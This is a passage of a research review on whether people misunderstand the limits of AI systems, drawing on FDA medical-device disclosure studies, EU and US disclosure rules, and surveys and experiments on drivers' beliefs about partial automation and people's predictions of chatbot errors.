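If users misjudge a system because nobody told them its limits, the documents that makers and regulators publish should have gaps. Medical devices are a good place to check, because the FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, with summaries of the evidence behind them. Several teams have reviewed these records and counted what was missing. Their counts can't show that any clinician misunderstood a device, because a doctor may learn a tool's weaknesses from a colleague, or have a complete manual and never read it.

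### Public documents for AI medical devices

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices that the FDA authorised between September 1995 and July 2023. The public summaries omitted the study design for 323 devices (46.7%), the training sample size for 368 (53.3%), and demographic information about the patients for 660 (95.5%). Only 42 summaries (6.1%) mentioned any risk to health, such as a false negative or a user misreading the result.

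Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. These devices overlap heavily with those in the earlier review, so this one is more an update than an independent confirmation. Makers reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%). For 218 (24.1%) they stated that they had done none, and for 180 (19.9%) they did not say whether they had done one. In 259 of the 505 cases with a study, readers could not tell whether the researchers had followed patients forward in time or used old records.

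The table shows the share of devices in each review for which each kind of information was public.

| Information | 691 devices to July 2023 | 903 devices to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) | 183 (20.3%) |
| Specificity | 152 (22.0%) | 176 (19.5%) |
| AUC | 43 (6.2%) | 82 (9.1%) |
| Breakdown by sex | 49 (7.1%) | 145 (16.1%) |
| Breakdown by age | 37 (5.4%) | 117 (13.0%) |

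A clinician who wants to know how often a positive result will be right in her own clinic needs the tool's sensitivity and specificity, but these figures are public for only about one device in five. Some of these gaps are harmless, because many radiology products measure an organ or sharpen an image, and sensitivity does not apply to a tool that does not sort patients into sick and healthy. But this does not justify leaving out patients' ages or the number of hospitals that took part in the tests, which was missing from 564 of the 691 summaries. Given the pneumonia results of Zech and colleagues, a buyer would want to know the number of hospitals early on.

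The figures that makers do publish may be imprecise. Among the summaries in the 691-device review that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Suppose 50 of those 300 patients had the disease and the tool caught 45 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tool might miss as many as one case in five or as few as one in 23. If ten of the 50 were over 75 and the tool caught all ten, it could still miss up to about 26% of cases in that age group, at 95% confidence.

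Almost all of this missing information would be easy to explain. A maker that ran a study knows how many patients were in it and how old they were, and could report both in one line. Yet for 322 of the 505 devices with a clinical study, the public documents did not report sensitivity. The 218 devices with no clinical study are a different problem, because their makers may not know how they perform on patients. In both cases, the software's complexity is not why clinicians lack the information.

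The researchers who reviewed the 691 devices also considered the instructions for use but found nothing there that helped their analysis, and they could link only 272 of the devices (39.4%) to a peer-reviewed paper. The FDA may hold further evidence that it does not publish, and a hospital can ask a vendor for more before it signs a contract. Among devices the FDA cleared from 2021 onwards, 19.3% had some documented check for demographic bias, up from 2.5% before, but the share with documented results from a safety assessment fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

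Europe has no comparable public list of AI devices, so researchers there must gather documents product by product. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) did this for 14 Class IIb radiology products. The researchers looked for answers to 55 questions on vendors' websites, in scientific papers and in the European device database. The median product scored 29.1% and the best 60.9%. Warnings about using a product on different kinds of patients or in different medical settings were scarce. Every question counts equally, including those on consent and data protection, so a low score does not always mean that safety information was missing.

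### Trials and recalls

An accurate device may still not help patients, for example if doctors ignore it or its false alarms lead to needless biopsies. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although their breakdown lists four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve of the 34 had results posted on the trial registry. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or a return to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

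Three is probably too low a count. The team found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Most AI devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older product, and devices without AI can take the same route with just as little evidence. The shortage of evidence may therefore have more to do with device regulation than with machine learning.

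The count is a good reason to doubt that AI devices in general make patients healthier. It matters less for whether clinicians know a tool's limits, because a trial that measures deaths can show that the tool helps on average without showing which patients it fails. Results broken down by type of patient would be more useful for understanding those limits, but only nine of the 34 trials reported them.

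Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked whether devices with less clinical evidence were recalled more often, using the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had reviewed. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study, 7.2% of those whose documents didn't say whether there was one, and 2.6% of those with a study. The difference became uncertain once the researchers adjusted for other features, such as whether the product included hardware. After this adjustment, devices with missing study information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

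The most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was "use", meaning that people had not used the product as its maker expected. It affected 12 devices. This could be a sign of misunderstanding, but the problem codes do not distinguish users who misread the instructions from those who never received them or were in a hurry.

### Duties to inform users

European law will eventually require makers to supply much of what the American summaries leave out. The AI Act's rule on information for users, published online in the European Commission's *Article 13* as amended in July 2026, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its intended purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. The instructions must also cover risks from foreseeable misuse, updates the maker planned in advance, and the measures that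 let people oversee the system.

The wording of Article 13 has some gaps. A maker has to report performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy covers those that are known and foreseeable, so a maker would not have to disclose a weakness that nobody had looked for. The instructions also go to the "deployer", which for a sepsis alert would usually be the hospital, and the article has no rule on how they should reach the patient or the nurse who answers the alert.

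Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these do not bind makers of medical devices until August 2028, and they hardly apply to carmakers. MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, describes the postponement in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* as one of its key recommendations.

Until then, European clinicians depend on the older law. *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* explains that this law requires makers to supply safety and quality information relevant to the user. But *How AI should be used in radiology* points out that the law's definition of intended use does not itself list what a statement of intended use must include. Like the definition in the AI Act, it also covers promotional material, so a hospital may have to read the brochure as well as the manual.

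The US FDA's main guidance on AI devices is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what the agency would like makers to submit when they seek permission to sell an AI device. The FDA issued it in January 2025 and still had it marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. The final version is on the agency's B-list, for guidance it will publish as resources allow, and its recommendations will not be binding. In the meantime, makers follow the general labelling rules for medical devices, which apply whether or not a product contains AI.

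The FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), deals with changes to an AI device that the maker describes to the regulator in advance. Telling doctors about these changes matters just as much, since an update can introduce errors in cases that the old version got right.

The most specific American disclosure duty is about to end. It covers predictive software in electronic health records, such as software that scores a patient's risk of getting worse. In its HTI-1 rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) set new conditions for companies whose health-record software it certifies. Companies that supplied a predictive tool as part of their certified software had to provide detailed "source attributes", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT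 Certification Program* (2026). These attributes, known in the field as "model cards", describe how developers designed and tested the tool.

Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reported the government's estimate that certified software, which the rule covers, supports care delivered by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. Officials wanted all of these users to have the same basic information to judge whether an algorithm was valid, safe and suited to their patients.

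On 28 October 2026, ONC published a new rule, HTI-5, which takes effect on 28 December and removes the model cards. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule drops every source-attribute requirement, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still owe hospitals information under their contracts, FDA rules or laws against discrimination. But those duties vary by product and customer, while the model cards were meant to be the same for everyone.

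When ONC proposed the change, it argued that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, which also mentions the White House's wish to regulate AI less. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported. The hospital staff who choose and test software also use that information, and the association that represents their employers wanted it kept, though ONC may be right that doctors seldom open a model card during a shift.

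### What drivers believe about partial automation

Documents for cars can also have gaps, as crash investigators found in a Ford owner's manual. Surveys give more direct evidence of misunderstanding because they record what drivers say they believe, but they do not record how those drivers behave on the road.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, roughly 200 for each of three Level 2 systems, all of which need constant supervision. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of those with ProPILOT Assist, from Nissan and its luxury brand Infiniti.

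Chance could explain some of the differences between systems. With 200 owners per system, the 11-point difference between Super Cruise and Autopilot has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true difference may be close to zero. The 30-point difference between Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist has a margin of error of about 8 points and is far too large to be due to chance.

Complexity alone does not explain well why drivers misjudged these cars either. If the three systems were equally complex and their owners alike, complexity alone would lead all three groups to misjudge them at similar rates. It could therefore account for at most the 12% common to all three groups, and something else would have to account for the other 30 percentage points among Autopilot users and 41 among Super Cruise users.

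Design is one possible explanation. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, which could easily make them think the car needs less help than it does. But Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist both required hands on the wheel, so hands-free driving cannot explain the gap between those two. They did differ in how they responded when the driver steered, and in whether they locked out drivers who ignored warnings.

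Marketing may also influence what drivers believe. IIHS pointed to Cadillac commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song, and to the name Autopilot, which recalls the systems in airliners. The name "ProPILOT Assist" also refers to a pilot, but it includes the word "assist." A survey of owners cannot separate the effect of a name from the effect of the product, but experiments that change only the name can.

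The owners also differed. Most Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, while ProPILOT Assist users were about evenly split. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and a quarter of Autopilot users were under 35. Someone who wants a self-driving car may also be more likely to buy a Tesla than a Nissan. The systems differed in some capabilities too, and drivers may trust a system too much because it handles more situations. IIHS concluded only that design and marketing had probably contributed, and these data support little more than that.

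The word "comfortable" also makes the survey result hard to interpret. A driver can know that a car needs supervision and still feel comfortable neglecting it, as some people feel comfortable speeding. The 53% therefore includes both drivers who misunderstood the system and drivers who understood it and took the risk. Many respondents said they had to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't. Those drivers had seen the system fail, so inexperience with failures cannot explain their confidence.

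Some answers did show clear misunderstanding. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said the system had switched off and would not restart. This happens in a lockout, the last step after a driver ignores repeated warnings. But some of these drivers had confused a lockout with a temporary suspension, so they did not know whether their own behaviour had caused the shutdown.

### A survey with a right answer

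A later survey avoided the ambiguity by asking owners a factual question. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (IIHS, 2024) covered 1,260 regular users of systems from Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla. Each watched a video of a driver gently steering from one side of the lane to the other with the automation on, then said how they thought their own car would respond.

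IIHS had already tested the cars and found that the Ford and Nissan systems keep helping when the driver steers. The Tesla system stops centring the car in its lane, and the driver has to switch it back on. The General Motors system also stops, but it can resume by itself, sometimes after a lag, once the driver has returned to the centre of the lane and let go of the wheel. Owners of all four makes tended to believe that their system stayed on.

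The rule that the system stops steering when the driver steers is simple, and an owner can discover it on any drive, so an irregular error boundary does not explain this mistake. It is more understandable among General Motors owners, because a system that resumes by itself may seem never to have stopped. It is harder to explain among regular Tesla users. Perhaps people assume that a car works in the most convenient way and do not look closely enough to notice otherwise. If owners get a rule this simple wrong, some misunderstanding must have causes other than complexity.

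The survey also shows why stated beliefs are a poor guide to behavior. Most owners gave the same answer about steering, but those whose cars did allow it, the owners of Ford and Nissan systems, answered differently about what they would do. One video showed a pickup truck towing a trailer with its wheels on the lane line, and another showed the truck weaving. Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady truck, and 48% less likely with the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer away from the truck.

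The four brands make this a fairer comparison than the one in 2022. Each pair included one system that allowed hands-free driving (Ford's and General Motors') and one that did not (Nissan's and Tesla's), so hands-free design cannot be the whole explanation. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggested that drivers whose system switches off may become reluctant to steer because turning it back on is a nuisance. If so, these owners had picked up a habit from the car without forming a correct belief about it. The answers are only what people watching a video said they would do, and these owners, too, had chosen their own cars.

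### Clinicians

Medical surveys more often ask people to rate their own knowledge. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (2025) pooled 53 studies and estimated that 19.6% of physicians and trainees had high overall knowledge of AI, while 36.3% had low knowledge. The studies date from 2013 to 2024, so those shares have probably changed as AI has spread through medicine.

Newer surveys find wide use of AI but modest familiarity with it. Of 129 physicians in *A Survey on Perspectives Toward Artificial Intelligence Among Italian Interventional Cardiologists* (2026), 77.5% had used AI in some form, but only 31% rated their familiarity with it as good or high. The sample was not random, and physicians interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* (2026) had only 25 respondents,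 but that was 60% of the eligible doctors in Luxembourg. All 25 had used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and 22 had no formal training in AI. Five used the models to support clinical decisions.

In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (2026), a survey of about 440 physicians with intensive care experience, 53% disagreed that they knew where to find reliable information on AI in healthcare, which is consistent with the gaps in the device documents. About 87% agreed that the treating physician must always be able to comprehend an AI system's results, but a physician can comprehend a result without knowing which patients the tool gets wrong.

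Clinicians can know a particular tool's limits without knowing how AI works, so low general knowledge of AI does not show that they misunderstand the tool. Researchers could learn more with questions modeled on the IIHS steering question. They would ask clinicians what the tool they use does not search for, or how often it misses disease, and check the answers against the documentation. For many devices, though, the public documents do not contain the right answer.

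### Patients

Many patients may not know that AI is used in diagnosis. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) surveyed patients of an American safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Of those who responded, 84% knew of commercial uses of AI, but 43% had heard of its use in diagnosing disease. Only 5% of those invited responded. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble the hospital's patients, but weighting cannot correct for any special interest respondents had in the subject.

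People can trust AI without being very familiar with it. In *Understanding AI Acceptance in Healthcare and ‘Glue Ear’ Diagnosis* (2026), a survey of clinicians and service users about a common childhood ear condition, 23.2% of respondents were not at all familiar with AI in healthcare, but 87.2% trusted it to diagnose the condition, including those who trusted it only "a little".

Patients in a much larger survey were more reserved. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) surveyed about 13,500 patients, of whom 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. Overall, 48.5% were confident that AI would improve healthcare, compared with 77.3% of those who called themselves AI experts. Knowledge of AI may have made those patients more confident, or people who are enthusiastic about AI may be quicker to call themselves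 experts. We can't tell from these figures whether either group trusted AI too much, because that depends on how accurate the particular system is.

Patients seem to expect doctors to know the limits of AI tools for them. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 93.9% of 524 Americans in an online sample said that, for them to trust a doctor's decision, it was essential or very important that the doctor had formal training in the AI's limitations and errors. Most of the Luxembourg oncologists had no formal training in AI. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that it is also unsettled how much patients will be told about the AI used in their care. Patients who don't know that a tool is in use cannot ask whether the doctor understands it.

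Online discussions roughly show what worries people when no researcher has chosen the questions. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 6,514 posts about such concerns from medical forums on Reddit and sorted them by subject with a language model's help. Far more posts were about human oversight (31.6%) and safety (just under 30%) than about whether AI decisions could be explained (8.6%). The forums include patients, medical staff and students, and people who post about AI are hardly typical of any of these groups.

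Many patients who consult a chatbot on their own may not take its answer to a doctor. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (2026) surveyed 115 patients and relatives. Although 71 were at least moderately concerned about the accuracy of medical information from AI, 90 had not discussed such information with a health professional.

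## Experiments on how people learn where a system fails

Unlike surveys of owners who chose their own cars, experiments can assign people at random and change one thing at a time.

### Learning an error boundary

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to test whether an irregular error boundary is harder to learn than a simple one. Players watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each one was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was correct and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, so accepting was worthwhile on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16).

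The researchers chose at random which kinds of object counted as defective, so players could not rely on their own expertise. Players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Marvin's errors followed rules about visible features such as colour, size and shape. In the simple version, Marvin was wrong about every object with one combination of features, such as red and square. In the harder version, there were two combinations, for example red squares and small circles. Players scored lower with two combinations than with one, and also when each object had more features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues stress that scores differed even between systems with the same accuracy.

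The researchers also made the errors less consistent. In the first version, Marvin failed on every marked object and no others. In two other versions, it failed on 85% or 70% of the marked objects, and again on no others. Players improved with practice in all three versions, and by the end nearly all made the right choice. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the marked objects and 15% of the rest, only about half the players chose correctly, and practice barely helped.

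The payoffs may explain part of this result, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that people cannot learn a fuzzy boundary. Accepting Marvin's advice about an unmarked object earned 4 cents when Marvin never failed on those objects, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average when its error rate was 15%. A player who gave up and always pressed "compute" therefore lost only one cent per unmarked object on average, and had little reason to work out the rule.

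Even a simple rule took time to learn. Bansal and colleagues traced the choices of one player whose Marvin failed on small circles, in a version where each object had three features. She first learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles. After getting small blue circles wrong, she learned to reject its advice on those too. She realised that colour was irrelevant only after another mistake with a small red one. She made most of her errors before round 45, even though her feedback was better than most drivers or radiologists get. She found out immediately whether each choice was right, and she lost money when it was wrong.

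The rules also used features that players could see. A pneumonia network that responds to a hospital's X-ray equipment makes errors that its users cannot link to anything they notice, so its error boundary should be harder to learn than any in the game.

Each version had only 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not seriously playing. Some of those people may have been trying but never found the rule. If so, the results overstate how well people learn. The paper also presents most of its results as graphs, without significance tests. It is still the most direct test of the claim about complexity, though there are few others. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

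A small driving study supports the same conclusion. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise the situations in which a car's automation would predictably fail, then exposed them to those failures and to unpredictable ones, such as a mechanical fault. Before the predictable failures, the drivers changed where they looked, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. So drivers can use what they know about a limit if it is regular enough to teach.

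Bansal and colleagues also report that in their earlier experiments, people sometimes did worse after an update that made the AI more accurate but changed the error boundary they had learned.

### What people infer from a few answers

Unlike Marvin, which had one task, a chatbot will attempt almost any question. Nobody can learn its error boundary case by case, so people try a few questions and guess how it will do on the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this guessing with a "human generalization function", which is a person's estimate of the chance that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

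People constantly use what they know of someone's abilities to guess what else that person can do. Someone who can do college physics can almost certainly do elementary arithmetic, but we can't infer from this whether they know Japanese literature. Similar guesses about a language model can be wrong because its abilities need not go together in the same way.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at easier single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user may use the first only for arithmetic and trust the second with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the better model. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair of models, provided neither is always right or always wrong, some pattern of use makes the weaker one perform better, though the proof does not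 show that people actually use models that way.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then revealed how it had answered a different question and let participants revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. People did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to prompt a change.

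People's reactions were consistent enough that BERT, a small and fairly old language model, learned to predict from the text of two questions whether a person would revise their estimate, with an AUC of 0.81. It predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of what people would believe to score eight language models. The score is higher when people expect success on questions the model gets right and failure on those it gets wrong. The researchers varied the weight given to wrong answers to represent users who want to be 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure before relying on a model. The table gives the scores for a small model (Alpaca), a large one (Llama-2 70B) and the most capable of the eight (GPT-4).

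| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that a more capable model may therefore be worse for them when mistakes have serious consequences.

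The difference behind that conclusion is tiny. In the last column, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. One minus the score is roughly the probability people gave the model of answering those questions correctly, about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca. With 500 sampled pairs of questions and beliefs estimated by BERT, a one-point gap could easily be chance. A safer reading is that people were far too confident in both models on the questions the models got wrong, and that they were no better at predicting GPT-4's failures even though it is the more capable model.

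Llama-2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a sum in basic arithmetic wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed one that asked whether stabbing someone, or taking a child's games away as a punishment, was clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that Llama-2 would get the other question right.

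These models are now several generations old, and current ones would get few of the same questions wrong, so the scores don't describe today's chatbots. But people may well keep making the same kind of inference, because it works so well when they judge other people.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), a set of four experiments, found that people generalise more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. The paper attributes this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors, and warns that one system's mistake may damage people's opinion of other systems. Someone who reasons this way will reject good advice. People who don't know a system's error boundary can therefore trust it too little as well as too much, as one would expect if they are guessing.

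Understanding how a system works does not necessarily help people catch its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight*, researchers gave 48 people different descriptions of a writing assistant and asked them to write a cover letter with it. The assistant occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. People whose description conveyed the system's structure understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The sample is small, and writing a cover letter is a low-stakes task.

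### Drivers who expected the car to act

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what happens when the limit is simple and drivers have heard about it. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation, had to supervise a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. Each driver followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The drivers could also have seen the obstacle from a bend several seconds earlier.

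The first 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. Their car braked for the obstacle by itself, and only one driver steered before it braked. During the drive, 11 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 drivers, the researchers tried to remove both inattention and ignorance. Drivers who looked away too long got a warning. Sixteen of them read a manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. The other 60 had half an hour of training, up to two weeks beforehand, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. This time the car did not brake.

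Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, including five of the 16 who had read the manual and 16 of the 60 who had received training. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did no better, as nine of those 30 hit it, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. The groups are too small to draw conclusions from these differences, and the overall rate for drivers like these could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

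Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. They report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, and some of them never touched the wheel.

The limit behind these crashes, "it does not detect objects on the road", was simple and no one had concealed it, so an irregular error boundary cannot explain the crashes. The drivers' experience in the car seems to have outweighed what they had learned before they got in. One driver who crashed explained that the car had been braking for the vehicle ahead all along. People see slowing for a moving car and stopping for a parked one as a single skill, but this car could only do the first. People made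 the same kind of inference about Llama-2.

The drivers did not generalise from failures as readily. Fifteen minutes before they reached the garbage bag, the 16 who had read the manual experienced a different fault, in which the car drifted into the next lane. Six of them let it drift until it steered itself back. Five of the 16 still hit the bag after seeing this obvious mistake. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people generalised widely from a single AI error. However, the car's recovery may have reassured the drivers, and telling a researcher that a system seems unreliable takes less effort than grabbing the wheel.

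Inattention is also part of the explanation, although the study focuses on drivers who had their eyes on the threat. The five who hit the bag after reading the manual looked ahead throughout the final five seconds. Among the 60 trained drivers, however, about six of the 16 who crashed looked away at some point in those five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the half hour before.

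The interviews also call for some caution, because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into an inflatable car has a reason to say that they trusted the system. Some of those who hit the bag pointed out that this was a controlled test and probably not dangerous. Two said that they had actively decided not to intervene. The experiment also had no untrained group whose car failed to brake for the obstacle, so it can't show how many crashes the training prevented, though it may have prevented quite a few.

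The Volvo study also lacked a comparison group that drove manually. Wiggerich added one in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, which tested 39 members of the public in a Tesla Model 3 at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. After following another car for half an hour, three of the 20 drivers using Autopilot hit a stationary target, while none of the 19 manual drivers did. Chance could explain that difference (p = .079), but half of the Autopilot users came within one second of a collision, compared with none of the manual drivers.

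Part of the gap may come from following distance. The experimenters set Autopilot to its closest following distance and let manual drivers choose their own, so some manual drivers probably had more time to react. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found that drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time to spare, when using hands-off automation than when driving themselves. These comparisons show that people respond worse to a sudden hazard when they supervise a car than when they drive it, but not how much of the delay comes from false beliefs about the car and how much from inattention.

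### The same system under different names

Experimenters can also vary what people hear about a system without changing the system. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, used a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 systems, chosen at random. They gave the systems' names but not the brands or any description of what the systems did.

According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other system names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, and 3% with the others. About 800 people answered for each name, so a 15-point gap has a margin of error of roughly five points. Respondents were assigned names at random, so differences between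 Tesla buyers and Nissan buyers cannot explain the gap.

Autopilot had been in the news for years, and many respondents must have connected it with Tesla, so the survey did not quite test the word alone. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not require hands on the wheel, but at most a third of respondents thought it would be safe to let go. People were guessing from the name, and many underestimated what the system could do.

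For *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), researchers recruited 90 people who had never driven a Level 2 car and had them all drive the same Cadillac with Super Cruise on the road, its badges covered. Half of the drivers learned about the system under the name "AutonoDrive" and the other half under the name "DriveAssist". Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information, and neither contained anything false.

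The two versions differed in much more than the name. The AutonoDrive booklet and video showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. The video's narrator sounded energetic until he reached the limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist materials, the driver kept her hands in her lap near the wheel, and the narrator emphasised the limitations. The experiment therefore tested the marketing as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the name.

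Nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to pay attention all the time, but the groups differed in what they thought the car could do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's summary of the study (2020) reports that people in the AutonoDrive group were more likely to believe that the system would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, or to a car moving into their lane from the side. All of the training materials had stated that it would not. The AutonoDrive group also kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, they were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond.

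Complexity cannot explain the difference between the groups, because everyone drove the same car, but it may make such marketing more effective. A driver who could easily see what the car detects would have less need for hints from a brochure. Testing this would require varying the name and the error boundary in the same experiment, which none of these studies did.

About 35 minutes of driving did not correct the false beliefs. Many of the differences between the groups persisted, and Singer and Jenness found that some people came back more confident that the system could handle situations beyond its capabilities. This may be because those situations never arose during the drive. The researchers also compared a booklet, a video and a live demonstration on the road. People found the demonstration the most useful, but those who received it were also the most confident afterwards and the least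 likely to respond promptly when the car handed back control.

Longer experience with a system can correct false beliefs about it, at least in a simulator. Singer and Jenness describe an experiment by Beggiato and Krems in which 51 people read an accurate, incomplete or incorrect account of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Over three simulated drives in six weeks, their beliefs about its abilities became more accurate. People who had read an account that overstated its abilities ended up trusting it least. But in a later study on real roads, 15 drivers trained on the system's limitations tended to forget the ones they did not encounter. Because drivers rarely encounter the most dangerous limitations, they may forget those first.

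In a German simulator experiment, which Singer and Jenness also describe, Körber and colleagues gave people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a Level 3 car. Those with raised trust spent more time looking away from the road, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. Some of the inattention in the Volvo study may therefore have come from misplaced trust, though the comparison is imperfect because a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away.

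Descriptions influence beliefs about chatbots too. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), brief messages that presented language models as machines, tools or companions changed what people thought the models could know or intend. The messages also somewhat affected how much people relied on the models' answers when looking up information.

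Drivers can also misunderstand plain information from the car. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of a Mercedes dashboard that indicates when the car has stopped detecting the lane lines or has not detected a vehicle ahead. Half of the volunteers first learned what the icons meant. This helped many of them notice when the steering had become inactive, though they often could not explain why it had. With or without the lesson, most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the car to detect. Drivers can see that vehicle themselves and may not think to check whether the car has detected it.

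## Experiments with doctors and patients using AI for diagnosis

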